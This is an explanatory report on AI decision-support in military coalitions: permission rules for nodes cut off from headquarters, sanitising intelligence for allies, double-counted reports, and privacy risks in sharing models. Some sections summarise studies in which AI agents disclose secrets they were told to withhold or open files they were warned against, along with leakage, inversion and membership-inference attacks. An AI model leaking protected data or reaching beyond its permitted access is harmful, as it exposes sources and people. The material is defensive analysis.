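People can misread accurate data. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. About seven minutes later, the ship shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system linked its radar, computers and missiles. Kreps writes that, according to investigators, Aegis performed as designed and its operators misread ambiguous signals under stress.

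The ship's recordings showed the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code, but crew members reported an F-14 fighter descending towards them. One operator had picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Once the crew expected an attack, they interpreted later readings as signs of one.

However, saying that the system "performed as designed" does little to defend the design. The large screens didn't show altitude, so the crew had to read it as a number on a small display and compare successive readings in their heads to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. An arrow pointing up might have prevented the mistake. The brigade's map could likewise show the trend in a reading as well as its latest value.

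Kreps links the failure to poor preparation for degraded conditions, and worries that rapid fielding of AI leaves even less time to train for them. Exercises could give staff a map with stale positions, a spoofed track and a few confidence scores that are too high, then record which errors they notice. Better training and better displays would both have helped on the Vincennes, but it is hard to tell from one case which would have helped more.

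### Directive 3000.09 on lost communications

The United States once had an explicit rule for weapons that lose contact with their operators. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of Directive 3000.09, covered semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. Those that were part of unmanned platforms had to be designed so that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" they would not select and attack new targets by themselves. A drone sent against one tank could finish that attack after losing its link, but it could not select another tank to attack.

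The version that replaced it, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), doesn't contain that sentence. Its nearest equivalent requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, with or without a link, to complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that their commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". The rule therefore lets a weapon without a link continue while it is within its limits, but if it can't meet them it usually has to stop, because it can't obtain operator input.

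The deletion probably changes less than it first appears. Under both versions of the directive, a drone designed to start choosing its own targets when its link fails would generally need approval from three senior officials before development, and again before fielding. The current text exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this review only if they are not meant to act autonomously in any mode. The deletion did remove a plain rule that a tester could check by cutting the link and watching what the weapon did next.

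The new wording is also softer in places. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) points out that the 2012 directive called for testing to "ensure" that weapons met its standards, while the 2023 directive calls for "sufficient confidence" that they do. The deputy defence secretary can still waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

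A third version of the directive may be coming. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders an update within 90 days and annual reviews. The 90-day deadline passed in early September, and no new text appears to have been made public by early December. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the defence secretary must tell Congress's defence committees about any change within 30 days.

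The current directive covers only weapon systems, so none of this determines what the brigade's system may do. The detector and the agent can recommend a strike but can't carry one out. An armed force therefore has to write its own rule for decision-support software that loses contact.

### Three rules for a node out of contact

The simplest rule is to let the node *keep full permissions*. A unit may need its software most when it is alone, and its officers are still there to approve or reject each recommendation. War on the Rocks argues similarly that unreliable communications in the Indo-Pacific make autonomy in weapons more important, and that the human judgement that matters comes when somebody authorises force before deploying the weapon. By that reasoning, permissions that headquarters granted before the outage should last through it. But headquarters may have changed the rules since,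 for example by adding a hospital to the list of protected sites, and the node would follow the old ones for 72 hours.

Under the opposite rule, the node would lose all permissions at once. This limits what an enemy gains by capturing it, but an accidentally unplugged cable could also shut down the brigade's software. A milder version leaves the node in read-only mode. *Building Identity Resilience for the Front Lines of Disruption* (Olden, 2025) recommends identity software that can enforce such a mode when access is degraded, though Olden's company sells identity software. In read-only mode, the brigade's staff could open maps and old reports but couldn't enter new sightings, so their map would be three days old by the end of the outage.

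A compromise is to remove permissions in steps. Campbell (2026), in *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture*, calls this "authority decay" and uses the time since the node's last successful check-in as a stand-in for accumulated risk. The thresholds are 24, 48 and 72 hours, and planners can change them for each mission.

| Hours without contact | Keep full permissions | Lose all at once | Campbell's steps |
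|---|---|---|---|
| 0–24 | Everything | Nothing | Everything approved in advance |
| 24–48 | Everything | Nothing | Sensing, classifying and reporting, but no strike recommendations |
| 48–72 | Everything | Nothing | Passive sensing and status reports |
| Over 72 | Everything | Nothing | Self-preservation and a beacon |

On this schedule the brigade would lose strike recommendations after one day. After two days it would lose vehicle marking in drone video, even though its drones, power and detector all still worked. Campbell designed the steps mainly for drones and unattended ground sensors, which have no staff with them. He estimates the design's computing time and bandwidth but presents no working system.

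A headquarters would probably do better to tie each permission to the age of the information it depends on. Marking vehicles in live video needs nothing from the far end of the link, so that permission need not expire. A strike recommendation based on a 30-minute-old sighting of a moving vehicle should expire within minutes, even when the link works. Permission to recommend strikes near buildings could lapse when the list of protected sites is a day old. The agent's permission to change its own rules should end as soon as the link is lost, and Campbell's design never allows policy changes during disconnection.

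### Jamming the link to disarm the system

Any rule that removes permissions after lost contact gives the enemy a new reason to jam. If the node loses all its permissions at once, an enemy can disable it by jamming the link for a minute just before an attack. This is a strong reason to reject all-at-once removal for anything a unit needs in a fight.

If functions shut off in steps, the enemy has to keep jamming for 24 hours to remove strike recommendations and for 48 to stop vehicle marking. Each successful check-in restarts the clock. Campbell calculates that a sensor report with a quantum-resistant signature is 3,428 bytes. A renewal message of that size would take about three seconds to send over the 9.6-kilobit-per-second radio link Campbell assumes, so one three-second gap in a day of jamming could be enough. The jammer also has to transmit, which helps the brigade find it. If no gap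 appears, a courier could bring a signed renewal on a USB drive. Olden mentions USB drives as a way to deliver policy updates.

The 72-hour outage has no such gap, though, so without a courier the enemy would win this contest after one day. The enemy could even plan around the schedule, starting to jam on Monday morning and attacking on Wednesday, when the node had stopped classifying targets. Campbell's list of attacks on the design omits this one and mainly covers attempts to preserve permissions that should have expired, for example by turning back the clock, reusing old credentials or getting neighbouring nodes to vouch falsely.

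Some of Campbell's defences could help an enemy who wants the node to lose its authority. The node compares its clock with satellite time when it can, and a spoofed signal set three days ahead might make every permission expire within seconds. Campbell's proposed limits on clock drift should catch so large a jump if the engineers also apply them to satellite time. If the clock's battery fails and the clock resets to a date before the mission began, the node drops to zero authority. That makes sense for a sensor that a thief may have opened, but it would be a serious problem for a headquarters whose battery had simply worn out.

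If a node keeps its full permissions when cut off, an enemy cannot remove them by jamming its link. But an enemy who captures the node can isolate it so that no order withdrawing them arrives, then use it for as long as it has power and a working login.

At a staffed headquarters, unlike at a lone sensor, two officers could jointly renew an expiring permission with keys they carry, and the node would log each renewal. Jamming can't stop them, and someone who stole the node would also need both keys. But tired officers may renew everything out of habit, and they have no more information from outside than the node does. The same lack of information limits Campbell's proposal that neighbouring nodes vouch for one another, which would keep confidence in a node's identity high for 48 hours instead of 24. If all the brigade's nodes are behind the same broken link, none of them will have received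 notice that headquarters has withdrawn an account.

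## Sharing findings with allies while protecting the source

A brigade that keeps all its permissions during an outage still can't share everything it knows with its allies. Suppose its country's intelligence service intercepts an enemy officer's phone call ordering an armoured company to leave a sawmill at 21:00 and drive north. An allied battalion is camped beside the road north. The battalion's commander needs the warning, but if the enemy realises someone is listening, the officer will stop using the phone.

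The brigade therefore shares derived intelligence, meaning the finding without the call. People often confuse three ways of preparing material for wider release:

- *Redacting* removes parts of a document and leaves the rest unchanged. The ally would get the transcript with the names and phone number blacked out.
- *Sanitising* rewrites the finding so that it no longer points to the source. The ally would read "An armoured company will probably move north tonight."
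- *Downgrading* lowers the classification and leaves the text alone. An official might decide that a top-secret transcript is now only secret, perhaps because the enemy has since abandoned the phone.

Only sanitising lets findings be shared with allies while protecting the source. A redacted transcript of a phone call is still recognisable as one, which reveals how the information was collected. Downgrading lets more people at home read the material but doesn't change which countries may see it. ODNI's *ICD 710*, a directive from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, directs originators to decide on classification separately from limits on dissemination.

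### From the intercept to an ally's screen

The service that recorded the call is its originator and chooses the markings. One of the stricter American markings is ORCON ("originator controlled"), which generally means that recipients need the originator's consent before passing the report on. This leaves the decision with people who know how easily they could lose the source, but it also prevents the brigade's intelligence officer from releasing the warning alone.

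The originator can save time by attaching a *tear line*, a passage that gives the substance of the report without identifying sources or methods. With a paper report, staff could tear the page above this passage and hand over the lower part. ODNI's 2012 directive *Tearline Production and Dissemination* requires tear lines on ORCON reports that contain threat information, except for exempt kinds such as the president's daily brief. The tear line must be consistent with the full report, so an agency can't protect a source by giving allies a false version.

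If a report has no tear line, a recipient can request one. Originators generally have seven days to answer a routine request and at most 24 hours for an urgent one. The armoured company leaves in seven hours, so even an urgent request could be answered too late. For an imminent threat, the originator must meet the requester's deadline. But the directive defines urgency by danger to Americans or the United States, so a threat to an allied battalion alone may not qualify. If the brigade's link is down, the request won't arrive, which is a good reason to write tear lines when the report is first issued.

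Next, the tear line gets a machine-readable label. STANAG 4774, a NATO standardisation agreement, defines a label that gives the security policy, the classification and any further limits, such as the countries allowed to read the text. STANAG 4778 defines how to bind the label to the data. According to *STANAG 4774 / 4778 Classification Labels*, a product's documentation, binding lets software detect if anyone has altered or detached the label. NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017) covers bindings of various strengths, so a buyer should ask which one a product uses. Even the strongest binding can't show that the label was right, so if an officer mistakenly marks the transcript itself as releasable, every gateway will let it through.

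Software then compares the label with the reader's clearance, never with another label, according to Isode (2026), which sells secure messaging software. When the label comes from another country, the software first needs a table of equivalents. NATO has four classification levels and Britain has three, so some levels have no exact counterpart and somebody has to decide whether to match them to a higher or lower level.

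*Attribute-based access control* adds conditions such as the reader's nationality, role, mission and location. An allied liaison officer might be able to open a report at brigade headquarters but not on a tablet at the front. These checks matter for AI because whatever an agent finds in its archive goes into the model's prompt. Collins (2026), in *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield*, relays a warning from Ron Wilcom, who works for a government contractor, that a search tool that ignores classification could retrieve documents the analyst isn't cleared to read. Wilcom recommends one shared index with strong attribute-based filtering, since separate stores can lose context. The filter has to run before the passages reach the model, which may otherwise use them.

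The tear line leaves the national network through a cross-domain solution, a gateway that reads the label, checks the file's format, strips hidden data such as editing history, and may hold doubtful messages for a person to review. Complaints about these gateways remain common. Defense One reports that Bala Selvam, the special operations technology chief who designed the small Pacific computing nodes, joked to an audience that if he solved the Pentagon's cross-domain problem, he would put it on his tombstone.

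Beyond the gateway, the allied commander reads the warning on a *mission partner environment*, the American term for a network that coalition members share for a particular mission. NATO's framework for building such networks is Federated Mission Networking, and its fifth set of specifications lists both labelling standards. Because all the partners use the shared network, anything placed on it has to be releasable to all of them. If the brigade may tell one ally about the armoured company but not the other, it needs a separate channel or further access limits inside the network.

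### What a report reveals without names

The sanitised warning contains no names, but it can still reveal how the brigade learned of the move. An enemy who obtains it can ask who knew the details it contains. The numbers below are invented.

| Wording of the warning | Enemy soldiers who knew this at 14:10 |
|---|---|
| A company may move in the next few days | 400 |
| A company will move north tonight | 60 |
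| A company will move north at 21:00 | 9 |
| A company will leave the sawmill at 21:00, on orders given at 14:02 | 2 |

The last version leaves the enemy two phones to check. Precise data can also reveal a machine. *A Conceptual Architecture for Contractual Data Sharing in a Decentralised Environment* (2019) gives the example of a coalition member whose images are so sharp that sharing them would disclose a secret capability.

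*Timing* is another clue. If the battalion starts digging in at 14:10, when no drone has been near the sawmill all day, the enemy may suspect the phone. *Coverage* is a clue that takes longer to notice. If the brigade's warnings always concern units whose officers use phones, never those that send couriers, and stop on the day one officer changes handsets, the pattern might become visible over fifty warnings, though no single warning would show it.

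The brigade can delay the report, make it vaguer, or create another explanation for how it knows by flying a drone over the sawmill and sharing the pictures. The British did something similar in the Second World War, when they sent reconnaissance aircraft over convoys they had already located from decrypted messages. Each option has a drawback. For example, writing "tonight" instead of "21:00" helps protect the phone as a source, but the battalion then has to stay alert from dusk.

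Harmless facts can also become secret in combination. *Fusing restricted information* (Jändel, Svenson and Johansson, 2017), written for the Swedish Defence Research Agency, lists eight possible orders in which software could filter two databases for secrets, merge them and build a classifier. If the connection between the databases is the only secret, just the three orders that merge before filtering can work. Someone who can see all the tear lines therefore has to check what they reveal together.

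### Noninterference and two ways to build the agent

A strict definition of "no leak" comes from Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*. Existing access rules blocked particular flows of secret information but, as Purdue University's *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* explains, did not define what it meant for no forbidden flow to exist. *Noninterference* means that secret inputs have no effect on what an uncleared user sees. Let w be everything the system receives, in order, and purge(w) the same sequence with the secret inputs deleted. For every possible w, the output to the uncleared user must satisfy:

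out(w) = out(purge(w))

In the brigade's case, the ally's screen must look the same whether or not the service intercepted the call, including the length of each answer and how long it takes to appear. Language models choose their words partly at random, so for them each possible answer must be just as likely whether or not the service intercepted the call.

Strict noninterference would forbid the tear line too, because the warning would not exist without the call. *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies* (Reid, 2019) summarises John Rushby's 1992 extension of the theory to policies under which information may pass only through a named intermediary. The brigade's intermediary would be a release officer, and secret material could affect what the ally sees only through text the officer had approved.

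The brigade could build either of two kinds of agent to answer its allies. An agent with *filtered output* reads everything, including the call, and another program checks each draft for secrets before it goes to the ally. An agent with *releasable inputs* runs separately and reads only tear lines and other material that the ally is allowed to see.

The agent that receives only releasable inputs can't leak the call, because its answers would be the same if the call had never taken place. This guarantee fails if the secret reaches the agent another way, such as through shared memory, a shared processor that slows down when secret work arrives, or model weights trained on secret material. The guarantee also covers only what the brigade withheld, so the agent may well identify the phone if the released tear lines together point to it.

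This design also loses information. If nobody has written a tear line, the agent will tell the battalion that it has no reports of movement on the road. Jändel and colleagues describe the same problem, in which users have to rely on a picture that their own organisation knows to be wrong. An agent with filtered output could warn the battalion at 14:03, but its filter would have to catch every phrase, omission and combination that points to the call, and one miss could lose the source.

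A third option is to track labels inside the agent. *SPA* (2026) describes a system, FIDES, that combines the labels of everything its planning model has read. One restricted document therefore affects everything after it, so if the brigade's agent reads 40 releasable reports and one intercept, its whole summary becomes national-only. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reduce this problem by letting an agent open a separate conversation for a task and then discard it. They also give a machine-checked proof of a form of noninterference for every agent written in their language, though whether a program finishes can still reveal a little information. Such controls can hinder an agent's work. Garby and colleagues report that switching on the policy checks in another system, CaMeL, halved its usefulness on a set of banking tasks.

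The brigade would probably do best with two agents. One could read everything and draft tear lines for the release officer, and the other could answer allies using only what the officer approved. The officer then becomes the weak point, particularly if they start approving drafts out of habit. A fixed message format would help. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that free text can carry confidential details, and that a fixed format limits this risk but doesn't eliminate it. A form with 8 unit types, 100 map squares and 4 time windows allows only 3,200 different messages, so each can carry fewer than 12 bits of information, while a paragraph of free text can carry hundreds.

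### How often agents disclose what they should withhold

Recent tests suggest that relying on a model to decide what to withhold is weak protection. The tests use office and personal data rather than intelligence, but the task is similar because the model must use some of the information and keep the rest private.

One of them comes close to comparing the two designs. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 288 cases in which several conversations together revealed something sensitive about a person, although no single conversation did. They then gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, an ordinary task, such as writing a message about a changed payment date, and told it not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. When the model had all the conversations, it stated the full secret in at least two of three attempts in 22.9% of cases.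 It never did so without them.

Withholding the conversations made the model safer but less useful. Without them, it declined all or part of the request in 53% of its answers, compared with 4% when it had them, and its average helpfulness score fell from 1.83 to 0.94 out of 3. Memory systems that retrieved at most five items were between the two on secrecy, revealing the full secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases.

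Larger models have the same problem. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin et al., 2026) tested nine models on simulated office tasks with four facts to pass on and four to withhold. The share of cases in which a model disclosed at least one sensitive fact ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3, but DeepSeek-R1 also passed on only 53% of the facts it was supposed to share. GPT-5 passed on 93% and disclosed something sensitive in 27.8% of cases. Its disclosure rate was lower, at 16.7%, on tasks with an outside recipient, which are the closest to coalition work, but that is still too high for a coalition that sends hundreds of summaries a week.

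An output filter may come too late, because agents often collect information they don't need. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) recorded what ten agents opened while completing 1,182 cases, some of which tested whether they would open files whose names included a warning not to. The agents took in sensitive data outside the task in 7% to 52% of cases, and instructions to be careful prevented only a small part of this. The brigade should therefore limit what an agent can open, as well as telling it what to leave alone.

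A model can reveal a secret without ever stating it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) told eight leading models to protect a number. All eight refused every direct request for it, but the number slightly changed their answers to harmless questions, partly because the models avoided using it. With a decoder trained on each model, the researchers recovered a four-digit number exactly in up to 82% of trials on the most revealing model, while two models leaked nothing measurable at that length. The attack shows that a filter that checks every word of a model's output can still miss a leak. However, it requires many answers and a secret of known length, so it is a poor way to learn about one phone call.

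Most of these models date from 2025 or early 2026, and newer ones may do better. But Fu et al., Zhang et al. and Fairoze et al. all found that more capable or helpful models tended to leak more, with exceptions, so progress won't necessarily solve the problem.

Automated classification is also too unreliable to work alone. In *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026) trained programs to sort US diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks into sensitive and non-sensitive. One simple program reached 99% accuracy, mainly because the text still contained marks such as "(S)" for secret. Without these marks, its accuracy fell to 86%. The best program reached 89% and missed about 13% of the sensitive cables. If the brigade used it on 1,000 sensitive and 1,000 harmless reports, at the same error rates it would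 release about 133 of the sensitive ones and block about 80 of the harmless ones. The program could help a human reviewer decide what to read first, but it shouldn't release reports without human review.

There doesn't seem to be a public test of AI-written tear lines for military sources. The brigade could run a small one by having the agent write 50 tear lines from intercepts and 50 from drone video, then asking analysts to guess which is which. The wording hides the type of source fairly well if they are right about half the time, but not if they are right 80 times out of 100. The analysts should also see the tear lines in batches, with dates, because patterns of timing and coverage don't show up in a single one.

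### One report counted three times

Sharing a finding without its source creates a different problem when the finding comes back to the sender. Before the intercepted call, the brigade's staff put the chance of an attack that night at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. A report's *likelihood ratio* is how many times more likely the report would be if an attack were coming than if it weren't. The call's ratio is 4, so it multiplies the odds by 4 and raises the chance to 50%.

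The brigade sends a tear line to both allies. Each ally rewrites it in its own daily summary, and the brigade receives both summaries. If the brigade's agent treats them as independent reports, it multiplies by 4 two more times.

| Reports counted | Odds | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| The intercepted call | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The call and one ally's summary | 4 to 1 | 80% |
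| The call and both allies' summaries | 16 to 1 | 94% |

Nobody has learned anything since the first report, so the right estimate is still 50%. The staff may feel especially sure of the 94% figure because three countries seem to agree. *Decentralized Data Fusion*, by Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues, calls this reuse *data incest* and notes that keeping track of shared information can be cumbersome or even impossible. Language models probably make this tracking harder because they reword each summary, so the copies no longer look alike.

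The miscalculation grows quickly when two systems keep exchanging estimates. *State Estimation* (2026) describes this as circular reasoning. Suppose two headquarters independently locate the armoured company, each with a typical error of 100 metres. Combining the two estimates properly would reduce the error to about 71 metres. Instead, they take turns sending each other their latest estimate, and each treats what it receives as new information. After ten messages, one of them calculates its error as 8 metres, but the actual error is about 73 metres.

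*Covariance intersection* is a way to combine estimates without knowing how much information they share. For a single quantity, such as distance along a road, the rule is:

1/V = w/V₁ + (1 − w)/V₂

V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two estimates (the typical error squared), V is the variance of the result, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The ordinary formula for combining independent estimates adds 1/V₁ and 1/V₂ in full. Covariance intersection gives them weights that add up to 1, so the same evidence can't count twice. If both estimates have a variance of 1, the ordinary formula gives 0.5, while covariance intersection gives 1, the same variance as either estimate alone.

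The method is more useful when the estimates have different strengths. Suppose one ally's estimate is good to 100 metres east–west and 400 metres north–south, and the other's is the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives about 137 metres in both directions. If the staff knew the estimates were independent, they could claim 97 metres. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* explains that the method never understates the uncertainty, however much the inputs overlap, provided the uncertainty given for each input is accurate. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved that it is the best such method for two estimates whose overlap is completely unknown, though not necessarily for three or more.

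A similar weighted average works for probabilities. If both allies report a 50% chance of attack, the brigade stays at 50%, which is correct if they are repeating its own report. But if each ally started at 20% and had its own independent report with a likelihood ratio of 4, the correct estimate would be 80%. Covariance intersection protects against false confidence by discarding some real corroboration, which a commander who needs to decide before 21:00 may badly want.

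### Telling allies what is new without telling them the source

To recover the lost information, the allies need *provenance*, a record of where each finding came from. *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (2026) explains that two sets of reports can have identical confidence scores when one has a single origin and the other has several, so no calculation on the scores alone can distinguish them. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* already requires provenance for another purpose. Covered products must carry enough sourcing information for readers to judge the sources and find them.

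The brigade can't give that to its allies. *Privacy Aspects of Provenance Queries* (2021) describes a natural conflict between provenance and privacy, because good provenance can let a reader reconstruct the original data. A vaguer description of the source still helps readers judge its quality, but not whether it is independent of other sources. If two summaries cite "a reliable source", they could be citing the same source or two different ones.

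An *opaque source identifier* partly solves the problem. The originator attaches a random code, such as 7F3K, to the report of the call, and every later summary that uses the report keeps the code. When both allies' summaries come back with 7F3K, the brigade's software counts the report once and stays at 50%. This also works during an outage, because the software only has to compare codes. The code should be random rather than a scrambled version of the source's name or phone number, because an enemy who learned the scrambling method could apply it to a list of suspects and look for a match.

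A code for each report can't show that two reports came from the same phone. If the enemy officer knows about the interception and is lying, both reports will be false, yet they will carry different codes and appear to support each other. A permanent code for each source would show the connection, but anyone who collected the reports under one code could study what the source covers. Thirty reports about the same regiment, all from weekdays, would reveal a lot about an unnamed source. Changing the code every week reduces this exposure but makes it easier to count the same source twice.

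The originator could instead keep the source list private and only answer whether two given reports share a source. The brigade couldn't ask while its link was down, and an ally who asked about enough pairs could work out which reports share a source. Different countries may also unknowingly use the same informant under different codes. *Double Blind Comparisons using Groups with Infeasible Inversion* (2011) proposes a cryptographic way to match records held in separate databases, which might find such cases. But a match would tell each country that the other was using the same informant.

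Some reports will arrive without a code because an officer retyped them or an older system dropped the code. The safe choice is to treat them as possible repeats. *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* proves that, under its counting rule, merging groups of reports can never increase the total evidence, so treating reports as repeats may make the brigade too cautious but not overconfident.

Codes also help when a source turns out to be unreliable. ODNI requires agencies to tell tear-line recipients promptly when their view of a source's credibility changes. If the phone calls were a deception, the originator could list the twelve affected codes, and allies' software could remove those reports from its calculations. But the list would also show that the reports had one source. Sending the withdrawals over several days might hide the connection, but allies would keep acting on the false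 reports not yet withdrawn.

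## Sharing models and training with allies

Allies can also share the software that produces findings, so that each can run it on its own data. Suppose an allied battalion wants the brigade's vehicle detector, which the brigade's country trained on secret drone images. The country has four options.

| What the ally gets | Works when the ally is cut off | What the ally could learn | Can the owner withdraw it? |
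|---|---|---|---|
| A finding | Yes, once it has arrived | The finding, and hints about the source | Only by asking |
| Access to the detector on the owner's server | No | The detector's answers to its queries | Yes, by closing the account |
| The detector's weights | Yes | Whatever it can work out from the weights | Only by asking |
| A part in training a joint detector | Yes, with its own copy | The same, plus anything its partners' contributions reveal | Only by asking |

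Giving an ally access to a model over a network leaves the owner with the most control, because the owner can log every query and limit their number. The owner can also tell from the queries which places and vehicles the ally is watching, and the ally may not like that.

### What weights and embeddings can reveal

*Memorisation* means that a model has stored part of its training data closely enough to reproduce it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2, a 32-billion-parameter language model whose training data are public. They gave it the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, and it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 0.74% of them. The rate was 0.04% for similar passages that date from after its training, which it shouldn't have been able to memorise. When they checked only the next ten tokens,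 7.5% of the training passages matched, but the comparison with later passages suggested that about a quarter of those matches were predictable text rather than memorisation.

Memorisation rates vary widely between documents. Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) cites earlier work showing that memorisation rises with the size of the model, the number of times an example is repeated and the length of the prompt. An intercept that staff have pasted into thirty summaries is therefore more likely to be memorised than one that appears once.

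Holding a model's weights makes it much easier to detect text the model has memorized. With up to 100,000 attempts at each passage, someone could reliably extract only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Cooper and colleagues detected the rest because they already had the book and could calculate the exact probability that the model gave to each passage, even when it was as low as 1 in 10²¹. An ally with the weights could do the same with any text it already had. If it suspected the brigade's country of reading its diplomats' messages, it could check whether a shared language model gave those messages suspiciously high probabilities.

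That check is a form of *membership inference*, judging whether a particular record was in a model's training data. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues identified 27.6% of a small image classifier's training images while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other images. They first trained many similar models on similar data for comparison, which an allied government probably has the resources to do. Language models seem harder to attack. In 2025 Hayes and colleagues tried strong attacks on language models of up to 1 billion parameters. Under realistic training conditions, the attacks scored below 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

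An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents the content of a text or image. The brigade's agent uses embeddings to search its archive. Sharing the search index without the reports may still reveal what they say, even though the numbers look meaningless. Reconstructing an input from the numbers a model turned it into is called *inversion*. In 2023, Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly from their embeddings. Their attack needed access to the same embedding model and worked best on short texts similar to its training data. The embedding of a secret report should therefore carry the same label as the report.

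### Federated learning step by step

To train a joint detector, the allies could simply pool their images. Verma, Calo and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Learning for Coalition Operations*, give two reasons why they might not: the data may be too large to send, or may reveal details of the equipment that collected it. *Federated learning* trains a joint model while each country's data stay at home. One round works as follows:

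1. A server sends the current detector to all three countries.
2. Each country trains its copy on its own images, which changes the weights.
3. Each country sends the server an *update*, the list of those changes. Suppose that for one weight the changes are +0.10, +0.40 and −0.20.
4. The server averages the updates, usually in proportion to the number of images. If the countries have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 images, the average is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.40 − 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.16. The server adds 0.16 to that weight, does the same for all the others, and sends back the joint detector.

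Training may take dozens of rounds. An update for a detector with 30 million weights, at two bytes each, is 60 megabytes, which the brigade's link could send in four minutes. An update for a language model with 30 billion weights would be 60 gigabytes and take 67 hours each way. Engineers can avoid this by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. If the added weights are 1% of the total, the transfer takes 40 minutes.

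The countries also have to label their data in the same way. Verma and colleagues list several obstacles, including partners that use different names for the same thing, have no examples of some categories, or train so slowly that the others have to wait. If one army labels every tracked vehicle a tank, averaging its model with the others will spread that labelling to them.

### What the updates leak, and how to hide them

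Federated learning keeps raw images with the ally that collected them, but the joint model can still memorise them, and an update can contain traces of them. In the simplest kind of model, training on one image changes each weight in proportion to the matching pixel value. If the pixel values are 2, 5 and 1, the changes might be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, which is a copy of the image at one-tenth the brightness.

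Larger networks mix the pixels together, so an attacker has to search for the image. In a *gradient inversion* attack, the attacker starts with a random image, calculates the update it would have caused, and keeps adjusting the image until the calculated update matches the real one. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested this attack on three object detectors. All three resisted it when trained normally, but one, YOLOv8-nano, became vulnerable when the clients used a setting meant for running a model rather than training it. The researchers concluded that reconstructing images was "improbable" in modern systems, even from an update based on a single image.

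Most of them work for Scaleout, which sells federated learning software. They also assumed a server that follows the rules, and excluded attackers who have learned from similar data what the images probably look like. The second assumption may suit a group of hospitals better than a coalition, because an allied intelligence service could well have its own footage of the same vehicles. Sweden's privacy authority was more cautious about a pilot project in which two healthcare providers trained a joint model on patient records. It found that the exchanged weights might expose sensitive information, and the project was not extended.

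*Secure aggregation* lets the server learn the total of the updates without seeing any one of them. Each pair of countries agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. In the example above, the three weighted contributions were 0.06, 0.12 and −0.02:

| Country | Contribution | Random numbers | What the server sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | +5 +2 | 7.06 |
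| B | 0.12 | −5 +8 | 3.12 |
| C | −0.02 | −2 −8 | −10.02 |
| Total | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |

This works much better for thousands of phones than for three countries. Country A can subtract its own contribution, 0.06, from the total and learn what B and C contributed together. If A and B cooperate, they can calculate C's update exactly, and in a coalition of two, each partner can calculate the other's update alone. Lost links also cause problems. If C drops out after A and B have sent their masked updates, the random numbers no longer cancel, and A and B have to reconstruct the missing ones or repeat the round.

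### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much anyone can learn about a single record from the finished model. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ by one record, M the training procedure, and S any set of models it might produce. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε (epsilon) means that adding or removing the record barely changes which model training produces. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. If δ is zero, the odds that the record was used can rise by a factor of at most e^ε once someone has seen the model.

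Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that the training data included a certain drone image. At ε = 1, the odds can rise to at most 2.72 to 9, a probability of about 23%.

| ε | Highest possible probability, starting from 10% |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 8 | 99.7% |

Engineers usually achieve this by limiting how far each image can change the weights and then adding random noise, which makes the model less accurate. In 2022 De and colleagues at DeepMind reached 81.4% accuracy at ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images on which ordinary training exceeds 95%. They lost much less accuracy on another test when they started from a model already trained on other images. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters trained at ε = 2. Google found no detectable memorisation in it, but judged it about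 as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

Protecting each record does not protect a whole collection programme. For a group of k records, the odds can grow by a factor of up to e^(kε). With ten images from the same secret drone and ε = 1, that factor is about 22,000, enough to raise the observer's probability from 10% to 99.96%. The actual rise may be smaller, but the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

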